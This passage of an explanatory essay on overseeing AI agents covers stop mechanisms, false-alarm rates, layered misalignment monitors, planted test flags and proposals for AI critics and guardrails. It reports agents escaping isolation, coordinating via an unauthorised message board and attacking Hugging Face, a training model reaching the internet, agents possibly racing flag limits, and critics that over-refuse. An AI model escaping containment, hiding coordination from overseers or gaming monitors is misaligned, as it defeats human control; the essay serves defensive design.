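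The evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. A 2024 model by the economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing predicts that prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold. The Chinese episode fits this prediction, but share prices also kept falling later that month, when there was no longer a breaker to make traders rush. An industry working group that reviewed the American halts of March 2020 concluded that they had calmed the market, and found little sign of a magnet effect. But three of those four halts came within minutes of the opening bell, after bad news overnight, so there was little earlier trading in which the effect could have appeared.

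A fixed pause makes more sense for a market than for an agent. In 15 minutes, thousands of traders can read the news, reconsider their orders and find money to buy. An agent gets no new information while it sits idle, so the passing of time is a reason to restart it only if the original problem is one that clears with time, such as an overloaded service.

Agents could show something like the magnet effect. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and the agent can see how many flags remain before a stop, it might learn to take the most important actions before reaching the limit. Claude Code's limit of three refusals in a row is the kind of count an agent could track this way. The comparison is speculative, but the precautions are simple. Designers can keep the count out of the agent's prompt and let a single flag hold any irreversible action, so that the agent gains nothing by hurrying.

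### Stopping a group of agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes agents that can "spawn" sub-agents for specific parts of a task without a person being involved. Suppose the clinic's agent gives four sub-agents 150 appointments each. If the clinic ends only the main agent's session, the sub-agents may keep copying and deleting. The texting service may also hold a batch of messages scheduled for the next morning.

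The harness can keep a record of which agent created which, so that stopping an agent also stops every agent below it. This is easier if each sub-agent has its own identity, because the logs then show which one did what. But the record covers only the connections the harness can detect.

Agents can make connections that nobody planned. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during internal cyber-security tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. An investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. About 700 then took part in the attack. OpenAI says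 these were research systems running with reduced safeguards. A stop that followed only the official connections between agents would have missed the message board.

Stopping so many agents one at a time is also unreliable. If each stop command independently has a 99.9% chance of working, the chance of stopping all 1,200 agents is $0.999^{1200}$, or about 30%. On average, 1.2 agents would keep running, and any of them might be able to create more.

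It is safer to stop the agents at something they all depend on. The NCSC advises that organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt agent activity immediately. Turner explains that, besides stopping the AI process, organisations may need to restrict network access quickly and cut communication between the agents and the model infrastructure.

Each of these measures stops something different. An agent cut off from its model cannot choose a next step, but any script it has already started will keep running, because the script doesn't need the model. Restricting network access keeps that script from reaching outside systems, but the script can still damage files on its own machine. Neither measure recalls a message that the texting service has already accepted. The clinic has to cancel those messages with the service, or send corrections if it is too late to cancel.

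Homeland Security Newswire recommends that organisations practise with a "stand-down drill", in which they order the agents to stop, then check that the agents can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. The article argues that organisations should run the drill while agents are working as a team, and give them no access to real systems until they pass. For the clinic, a good drill would stop the agents partway through work on a test calendar, with messages waiting to go out. Staff could then look for appointments missing from both calendars and check whether any messages still arrive.

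A company can run such a drill only on agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and from open environments, such as the public internet, where no central authority governs the agents. An organisation can act alone on the whole system only if it governs every agent in it.

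Suppose the clinic's agent has sent the new times to a hospital, whose own agent uses them to book patient transport. The clinic can stop its agent and revoke every credential, but the hospital's agent will keep booking cars an hour late. The two organisations would have to agree beforehand on how one tells the other to disregard an instruction. They could also give each instruction an expiry time, or have the hospital's agent check with the clinic's agent that an instruction is still valid before acting. If the clinic's agent had stopped by then, no confirmation would arrive and the hospital's staff would know to ask the clinic.

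## Who receives the flag and whether they act

A hold protects people only if the authoriser reads the flag and takes it seriously. Harmful actions are rare, so most flags are false even when the critics are accurate, and this makes the authoriser less likely to heed them.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. Its critics catch 83% of the harmful actions and flag 0.4% of the harmless ones, the same error rates given earlier for Claude Code's classifier. On an average day, the critics flag about four of the five harmful actions and about 200 of the 49,995 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 50 marks a harmful action.

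Let $b$ be the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), $d$ the share of those that the critics catch, and $f$ the share of harmless actions they flag. The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Catching more of the harmful actions would barely raise the share of flags that are real. Even if the critics caught all of them, only one flag in 41 would be real. For half the flags to be real, the critics could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 12,000, compared with one in 250 now.

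Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how well such a detector can perform.

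The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate of harmful actions. If one action in 100 were harmful, as might happen while someone is attacking the agent, about two-thirds of the same critics' flags would be correct. An authoriser should therefore take a flag more seriously when it concerns an agent that reads email from strangers than one that formats reports.

Anthropic's newer monitoring faces the same problem. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Each assessment includes a priority score for human review,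 and the method catches 94% of the conversations that the stronger classifier rates as high priority. Neither figure includes harm that the stronger classifier misses.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, and 187 alarms per bed per day were audible. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

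Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and found that 87% of the alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had encountered in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Busy periods could explain part of the delay, because they bring both more alarms and more work. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts showed a similar decline.

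People can also miss things because they are rare, even without any false alarms. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. If one flag in 50 is real, a person reviewing the flags may well get used to answering "harmless".

A trial on a heart unit at Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms by 89% (Whalen and colleagues, 2014). Many of the unit's alarms had silenced themselves once the patient's reading returned to normal, so nurses had little reason to respond to them. The hospital removed these self-silencing alarms, widened some of the heart-rate limits and made the remaining alarms sound until a nurse responded. The researchers found no harm from missed heart problems, but this was a small trial on one unit, and a rare harm might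 not have occurred during it. Paine and colleagues (2016) reviewed eight studies of ways to reduce alarms and called wider limits and short delays promising but unproven.

Security teams do work that is closer to reviewing agents, but the evidence from them is less direct. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day and that 71% of them experience burnout. Burnout has many causes, so this figure does not measure how often analysts overlook a real alert. Srikumar and Nguyen also point out that reviewing an agent can require specialist knowledge. For example, when an agent turns down a bank customer, the reviewer may have to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

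### Warnings that stopped nothing

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in its 2013 order against the firm. Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old trading function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened, new orders activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling after those orders had been filled.

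From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that named the routing system and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and the employees who received them generally didn't read such messages as they came in. Staff didn't use them to diagnose the fault after trading began, either. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

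The emails contained useful evidence, but no rule required trading to stop when they arrived, and nobody was assigned to answer them. Knight's main tool for monitoring its financial risk also depended on a person watching the screen. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the firm's risk limits.

In Uber's case, the system relied on a person who had no time to respond. On 18 March 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to a preliminary report published that May by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour. The company relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but the system was not designed to alert the operator.

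According to the NTSB's final report (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, because false alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres. The car therefore began to slow and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and greatly reduced the impact speed in the other three.

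The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop monitoring automation that usually works. Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, but disabling automatic braking left the operator to notice every danger unaided.

In a more recent case, people did read the warning and decided to let the work continue. Weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced the 27 June alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen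 an agent use the board, and had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

The decision may have seemed more reasonable that day than it does in hindsight. The evaluation tested hacking skills, so suspicious activity was normal and most of it was probably harmless. But whether the agents had left their permitted network is a narrower question than whether their behaviour was worrying. A fixed rule could have stopped the evaluation simply because they had left the network, and staff would have had to decide only whether it was safe to restart.

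### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). The system passes suspicious activity through several automated layers before it reaches a person. The table follows NDTV Profit's account.

| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity, using small, cheap classifiers | Flagged activity goes to Layer 1, along with a random 5% of the rest |
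| 1: AI reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to Layer 2 |
| 2: Investigating agent | The wider context, including the agent's other transcripts; it can also run code to test evidence | Sensitive cases go to Layer 3; in others, the security investigator can alert a person directly |
| 3: Automated investigation | The transcripts compared with network logs, system data and earlier incidents | The security investigator decides whether to alert a person |
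| Response teams | The evidence and the affected systems | People decide how to contain the incident |

OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. Internal Codex traffic and training runs for its most advanced models skip the probes and go directly to the AI reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. Layers 2 and 3 have separate investigators for security incidents, which may need an immediate response, and for alignment problems, which may only merit research.

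NDTV Profit reports that Layer 3 can end a case without telling anyone. The order of the steps implies that Layers 1 and 2 can too, since a case advances only if they find it suspicious. So a later layer can dismiss an earlier layer's flag, which a critic in the circuit-breaker pattern cannot do.

The base-rate calculation explains why OpenAI might accept this. Suppose the AI reviewer dismissed 95% of the company's 200 false flags a day but also 10% of the real ones. People would then receive about 14 flags a day instead of 204, and more than a quarter would be real. But the share of harmful actions that nobody hears about would rise from 17% to about 25%.

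Monitoring in OpenAI's system is asynchronous, so the agent's work generally continues during an investigation. The automated layers therefore mostly determine who hears about an action that has already run, and dismissing a flag does not give the agent permission to act. Some critical alerts pause the workload automatically, and those work as a circuit breaker.

The 5% sample helps OpenAI discover what the probes miss. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Sampling offers little protection against a single event, because a harmful action the probes miss has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. If the same misbehaviour occurs 50 times, the chance that at least one instance reaches the reviewer is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, but the reviewer still has to recognise it.

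This sample cannot show which flags the later layers wrongly dismiss, so a company could also have people read a random 5% of the dismissed flags. At 200 dismissals a day, they would read ten extra cases. If one dismissal in 100 were wrong, they would read a wrong one about every ten days, which is enough to detect a persistent fault but not to prevent most individual errors.

An earlier version of OpenAI's monitor caught every case that employees had reported independently, according to Blockchain News. That is encouraging, but the test included only misbehaviour that somebody had noticed.

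OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolation, and more than 30 hours before the real breach. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran this test itself and that nobody has published an independent check. The outlet also reports that the incident began in evaluations where the company's misalignment monitors were not running. The result therefore supports both the wider coverage and the better detectors. The replay does not test whether the people on call would have stopped the agents, which they declined to do in June.

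An incident at OpenAI in September provides some evidence of how people respond to a flag. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Staff already knew what had happened in July, so they had good reason to take the alert seriously. It is less clear how they would respond after a year of false alerts.

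Flags can also reach people as a trend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks flags throughout training and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify a run. The company does not change the model's reward in response to a single flag, because doing so could teach the model the evasion described earlier.

### When the flag goes to a customer

The company that runs a monitor may not be allowed to read what the monitor finds. Some of Anthropic's business customers require it to keep no copies of their data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a trial service in which automated monitors scan conversations stored in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's staff cannot read them. When the monitors find a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security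 team.

The customer's team knows the business better than Anthropic does, and may know whether anyone asked the agent to open a particular database. But the Safety Case doesn't include the prompts or responses, so an investigator has to find the conversation in the company's storage before judging the concern. If the customer has nobody to do this, the monitor can still raise flags, but nobody decides whether to act on them.

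OpenAI similarly does not routinely send flagged cases from outside customers to its own reviewers. Where its system supports automatic intervention, it can pause the conversation and give the user information to review. That works well if the agent has exceeded the user's instructions, but not if the user is causing the harm. Business customers can also set up alerts to their own security teams.

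### Deadlines, defaults and routing

At three minutes each, the 204 daily flags in the earlier example would take about ten hours to read. One person could not do it in a working day, so some flags would wait overnight and the backlog would grow. The company has to decide in advance which flags come first and what happens to the rest. Its rules might look like this:

| Concern | Automatic response | Who receives the flag | Deadline | If nobody answers |
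|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has reached a forbidden network | End the session and cut its network access | The security engineer on call | 15 minutes | The session stays stopped and a second engineer gets the alert |
| The agent wants to delete a customer database | Hold the deletion | The database's owner | Four hours | The request expires without running |
| The agent has made an odd edit to a document with saved versions | Record the concern | The user, in a daily summary | End of the day | The edit stands and the flag stays open |

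The deadline should be shorter than the time the system can safely stay stopped. If no person can respond that quickly, as in the Uber crash, ordinary code has to stop the action and then alert someone.

If a flagged irreversible action runs by default after the review deadline, it could go ahead just because reviewers were too busy to check it. An attacker could exploit this by triggering hundreds of harmless flags and waiting for the dangerous one to expire. Keeping the action on hold by default prevents this, but the same flood of flags could then stop the company's work. Grouping flags about the same command makes the queue easier to read, but a decision about one action should not automatically clear the others.

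The stopping mechanism also needs a default for its own failures. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that OpenAI announced in November 2026 for its research systems. The software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether each research job may continue. When a monitor or a person orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the software denies every request. This default is safe for research, where the only consequence is usually a delay, but it could do harm in a hospital system that has to keep working.

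Each flag should go to someone who can answer the question it raises. The user can say what "clean up old branches" meant, while a security engineer is better placed to investigate a stolen password. Every flag also needs one named owner and a backup, because when a message goes to a large group, as Knight's emails did, each recipient can assume that someone else will respond. Less urgent concerns can go into a summary to reduce interruptions, much as removing self-silencing alarms did at the Boston hospital.

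Routing by severity works only if the critics rate severity well. If they mark half of their flags as urgent, reviewers will tire of the urgent queue too. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating monitoring on the deployments where a failure would do the most harm, such as loan decisions, and doing less for an agent that summarises meetings. Some harm in the lightly monitored work will then go unnoticed.

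### Planted test cases

A company can plant flags with known correct answers to measure whether its authorisers still read them. Airport security services do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. For an agent, the test could be a flagged request to send a customer list to an unknown address. The harness must block planted actions even if the authoriser approves them.

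Planted cases can also counteract the effect of rarity. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), people missed fewer rare items after short practice sessions in which they saw the items often and got immediate feedback on their answers. An authoriser might similarly start a shift with ten practice flags, five of which mark real problems.

An authoriser who catches all 20 planted cases in a month could still have a true miss rate as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The tests should resemble real problems, because people may learn to recognise artificial ones, and should include harmless actions so that an authoriser who refuses everything does not get a perfect score. The tests also take up some of the authoriser's attention, which they are meant to protect.

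Someone should test the whole alert path as well as the person who receives the flag. A planted flag at three in the morning would show whether the alert reaches a phone, whether the backup answers and whether the default takes effect. At Knight, a test message might have shown that nobody was reading those emails.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The law classes many systems used in hiring, credit and education as high-risk. The oversight measures must suit each system's risks, autonomy and setting.

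The people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it in a safe state, as described earlier.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using any high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

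A critic that flags concerns and a person who can stop the system could form part of a design that complies with Article 14, which does not require a person to approve every action. The article sets no limit on false alarms or response times, but a company would struggle to argue that its oversight is effective if one person receives 200 flags a day and has time to read half of them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A coding agent that a company uses only on its own ordinary software would usually fall into neither group.

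## Should a critic have the power to approve?

A model could read 204 flags in minutes. If it could also approve the actions it found harmless, it would eliminate most of the ten hours people spend reading flags each day. The circuit-breaker pattern gives up this saving, so it needs a good justification.

Suppose an agent maintains an online shop's servers. The supplier of the shop's payment software publishes a patch that closes a security hole, and the agent asks to install it on a Friday afternoon. Installing it might take the payment page offline, but waiting leaves the hole open to attackers.

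### Delay or damage

A deceived or faulty critic can stay silent or hold actions, but it cannot permit any. Suppose an attacker publishes a doctored patch and writes in its notes, for any AI that reads them, that the supplier has tested it. If the notes fool a critic, the patch still needs its usual permission, but a judge with the power to approve would be fooled into installing the attacker's software.

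The reply is that delay can itself cause damage. An attacker who wants to keep the security hole open only has to trick the critic into flagging the genuine patch. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a mathematical paper on filters for language models, points out that even a guardrail that prevents every unsafe output could create risk through what it excludes. The argument is therefore strong only when waiting is safe. The shop can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what to do during a hold, such as switching off the vulnerable payment method until an engineer answers.

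### Finding one fault or certifying the whole action

A critic can justify a flag by finding one problem, such as a patch from an unknown address, but a judge has to be satisfied about the source, the contents, the timing, the backup and anything else that could go wrong before approving.

For some policies, a critic can prove a violation but cannot always prove compliance. Suppose a policy forbids any program that would ever delete the customer table. A critic can run a copy of the program in isolation, and if the copy deletes the table, the critic has proof. If the table is still there after an hour, the program might still delete it later, and no method can determine for every possible program whether it will. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that, for models that can produce any finite text, a filter can block everything the policy forbids and nothing it allows only if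 some algorithm can determine whether any given output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. The proof does not show how often real guards make mistakes.

But the result limits critics as much as judges. If the permission rule already lets the program run, a critic that misses the delayed deletion does no better than a judge that approves it. Certifying can also be easier than finding faults when the question is narrow. Ordinary code can check that a patch carries the supplier's digital signature, while a critic could search the same patch for faults indefinitely. The argument is a good reason to treat the absence of flags as weak evidence, but the shop is protected only if permission depends on a stricter test than whether the critic raised a flag.

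### Who answers for the decision

If an engineer approves the patch and the shop loses a day's sales, the manager can ask the engineer why. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that a named person should be responsible for every consequential decision about powerful AI systems. A record made before the action would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. That person could then defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, and others could see whether someone had ignored a warning without giving a written reason.

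However, a person can take responsibility for delegating approval, as well as for a single approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves propose that every AI agent should have a named owner, a stated purpose, an expiry date and no more permissions than that purpose needs. An engineer could take responsibility on the same terms for letting a judge approve patches. That might be more meaningful accountability than having the same engineer sign 200 hurried approvals a day.

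Blame can also distort decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who face too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep the death rate down. The shop's engineer may find it easiest to defend leaving the patch on hold, since a critic has already warned about it. Accountability therefore requires a person to own the power to approve and be able to withdraw it, but does not by itself require a person to approve each action.

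### Tired people and attentive models

The best evidence for letting a model approve is Anthropic's test with planted commands, in which people blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. If the shop's engineer approves nearly everything, reserving approval for the engineer adds little protection.

Defenders of the pattern can answer that those people were worn down by constant prompts, whereas an authoriser would see only flagged actions and requests outside the standing permission. But to keep those requests rare, the shop has to make the standing permission fairly broad, and within it critics and a judge provide much the same protection. A judge can also approve requests outside it at once, which would otherwise wait for a person.

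Some judges avoid interrupting anyone. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer. The guard labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the user's instruction or unsafe. Allowed actions run immediately. For the other two labels, the guard explains its objection and the agent proposes a different action. A critic's flag could prompt the same revision without any power to approve, provided the new action falls within the standing permission. This would avoid some of the interruptions that lead people to prefer a judge.

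### Critics that flag too much

A critic that takes the blame for every miss and none for false flags has an incentive to flag more. Suppose it is penalised $M$ points for a miss and $F$ points for a false flag. If it estimates the probability of harm as $q$, flagging is the better choice when

$$q > \frac{F}{M+F}$$

With $M = 100$ and $F = 1$, the critic should flag anything with more than about a 1% chance of harm. If $F$ is zero, it should flag anything with any chance of harm. Developers can create the same incentive without a formal penalty by making the critic stricter after every incident and never looking at the harmless work it delayed.

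*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows both extremes in a simulation of guardrails that reject an action if its estimated harm is too high. One guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths but also little reward. Another, at a lax setting, rarely rejected anything and allowed frequent deaths. It usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of harm, even though it overestimated the danger of many safer ones.

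A critic blamed only for misses has reason to refuse everything, even if it also has the power to approve. The remedy is to count wrongful refusals as well as misses. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) proposes measuring the harmful content that gets through, the harmless content refused, the usefulness lost, and the time the checks take.

Another remedy is to have the critic state a probability and grade it with the Brier score described earlier. If the true chance of harm is $p$ and the critic states $s$, its expected score is

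$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2$$

The derivative with respect to $s$ is $2(s-p)$, so the score is lowest (best) when the critic states its honest estimate, $s = p$. People can then choose the threshold for stopping an action. But the company also has to find out whether unflagged actions did harm and judge what blocked ones would have done, which may be difficult.

### Safeguards that people switch off

A strict critic protects no one if its users turn it off. At one point, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. Mistaken interruptions can also spoil work that an agent would otherwise have finished.

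Suppose a strict critic catches 95% of harmful actions, but 40% of teams switch it off. If the teams are otherwise alike, it catches 57% overall. If a judge catches only 83%, but only 10% of teams switch it off, it catches about 75% overall. These figures are invented, but they show how a weaker safeguard can catch more harmful actions if fewer teams switch it off.

The burden comes from frequent stops, though, and a critic doesn't have to cause many. The shop could hold a flagged action only if it is hard to undo, and record other flags for later. It could also require a second person's consent before the agent's user can switch off the critics. If harmless work still stops constantly, a judge may well be the better choice for that work.

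### Weighing benefits against harms

A critic that looks only for faults might correctly report that a security patch could take the payment page offline, without mentioning that leaving the vulnerability open could be worse. Nearly all useful actions have some risk, so such a critic can object to almost any of them.

*AI Safety* (2026) also uses a software patch as an example. Before an agent installs the patch, a separate predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty. A deployment layer compares these estimates with preset safety thresholds before permitting the action.

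However, a critic can estimate benefits without having the power to approve. It could report that installation has a 2% chance of taking the page offline for an hour, while waiting until Monday gives attackers a 10% chance of getting in. The engineer could then decide how much revenue the shop should risk to protect its customers' data.

This answer fails if attackers might attack before the engineer arrives. The shop can prepare for some emergencies with a simple rule, such as automatically installing any signed security patch when a recent backup exists. But if a decision cannot wait for a person and no simple rule covers it, a model has to weigh the options, so the system contains a judge.

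### Drexler's open agencies

Several proposals for safer AI already use separate critics but give them different powers. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler suggests dividing the work of a single powerful agent among many systems. Some generate plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in limited steps with a budget and schedule. Independent monitoring then guides changes to the plan. Equally capable models could fill all of these roles.

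For the shop, the plans might be to install the patch now, wait until midnight, or close the payment page first. Critics that compare these plans can weigh their benefits, which a critic limited to finding faults cannot do. The critics are advisers if an engineer makes the final choice, but if the highest-ranked plan runs automatically, they have approved it and together act as a judge.

One reader of Drexler's proposal worried that it would be too slow to counter a hostile AI. Another replied that models could evaluate plans in real time, using perhaps 10 to 20 times as much hardware, which would turn the critics into judges. The first reader also objected that well-behaved systems could still behave badly as a group, for example because each faces pressure to win a larger budget. A critic that checks one plan at a time could miss such behavior.

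### Herd's internal review

Seth Herd's *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* puts the review inside the agent. A fresh copy of a language model reads the agent's plan and answers questions such as how it could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Other copies estimate how likely those outcomes are, and ordinary code averages their answers. The system can use the result to revise the plan. If the possible consequences exceed set levels of severity and likelihood, it can consult a person.

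These reviewers can send a plan back to the agent or escalate it to a person. But a plan that stays under the limits goes ahead without further permission, so the review as a whole acts as a judge. Averaging the reviewers' estimates also weakens a lone warning. If five reviewers put the chance of a serious outcome at 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 60%, the average is 14%. With a limit of 20%, no person would hear about the 60% estimate. A rule that stops the plan when any single estimate is high would catch it.

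Herd argues that one copy of the model would have to outsmart many others to carry out a deliberately harmful plan. The evidence on shared errors makes this less reassuring, since copies of a model are likely to overlook some of the same problems. Herd acknowledges that language models have serious blind spots and that internal review alone is not reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised. He also expects developers to resist a review that costs too much or rejects too many plans.

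### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI with no goals as a guardrail. This "Scientist AI" is meant to explain observations and estimate probabilities without trying to change the world. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit chosen by people. Actions below the limit could go ahead, so the guardrail would in effect have the power to approve.

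Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop the idea. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more precise version of the rule. Let $p_1$ be the estimated probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer, and $p_0$ the probability if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer when

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_1) - \operatorname{logit}(p_0) \ge \alpha$$

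Because logits are logarithms of odds, the rule measures how many times larger the odds of harm become. An increase from 1% to 3% gives a difference of about 1.12, and one from 0.01% to 0.03% gives about 1.10. The guardrail treats these two cases almost alike, even though the first adds 100 times as much absolute risk.

Small increases can also accumulate. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, an answer that raised the logit by 0.05 would pass. A hundred such answers, if their effects added up, would raise a risk from 0.01% to about 1.5%. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second threshold for the harm the whole series of answers may add.

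The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. According to the paper, situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and an agent would need a conservative action to fall back on. The shop's patch is such a situation, because blocking it leaves the hole open.

The main theorem asks how likely training is to produce a predictor that would be dangerous even behind this guardrail. It bounds the probability by

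$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Before training, the possible predictors can be sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how many times larger training can make that share. Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause in the world. These are reasoned assumptions rather than measurements, and the paper sets requirements for such a system without testing a finished one.

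If the argument holds, it addresses the worry that the guardrail might deceive people to pursue its own goal. It does not cover deliberate misuse, instructions planted by an attacker, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Today's reviewers often fail through honest mistakes, such as misreading a user's consent, so the theorem does little to justify giving them the power to approve.

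*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests replacing a single estimate of harm with a range, so that the guardrail can deploy an action, abstain or defer the decision. With a limit of 5%, for example, it might deploy for a range of 1–3%, abstain for 7–12% and defer for 2–9%. If deferring means asking a person, the guardrail decides only the clear cases and leaves the person to authorise or reject the uncertain ones.

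### Objections to an external guardrail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) questions whether any outside filter can make a powerful model safe. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models would respond harmfully to prompts that no filter much faster than the model could distinguish from innocent ones. It also describes cases in which even a filter with more computing power than the model could not recognise harmful outputs.

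They then raise a dilemma for the Scientist AI. A guardrail weaker than the agent may miss dangerous requests, but if the guardrail is equally capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. Bengio accepts that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, as quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

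One answer to the dilemma is that an AI built only to predict may still need an agent to do the work. Ball and colleagues' proofs also rely on specially constructed cases, so they rule out a universal guarantee but don't show that filters usually fail. The proofs still make it unwise to let an untrusted agent take an irreversible action on a guardrail's approval alone.

The Scientist AI could work without the power to approve. The shop could treat an estimate above the limit as a flag and require separate permission for every action, however low the estimate.

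### When a warning is not enough

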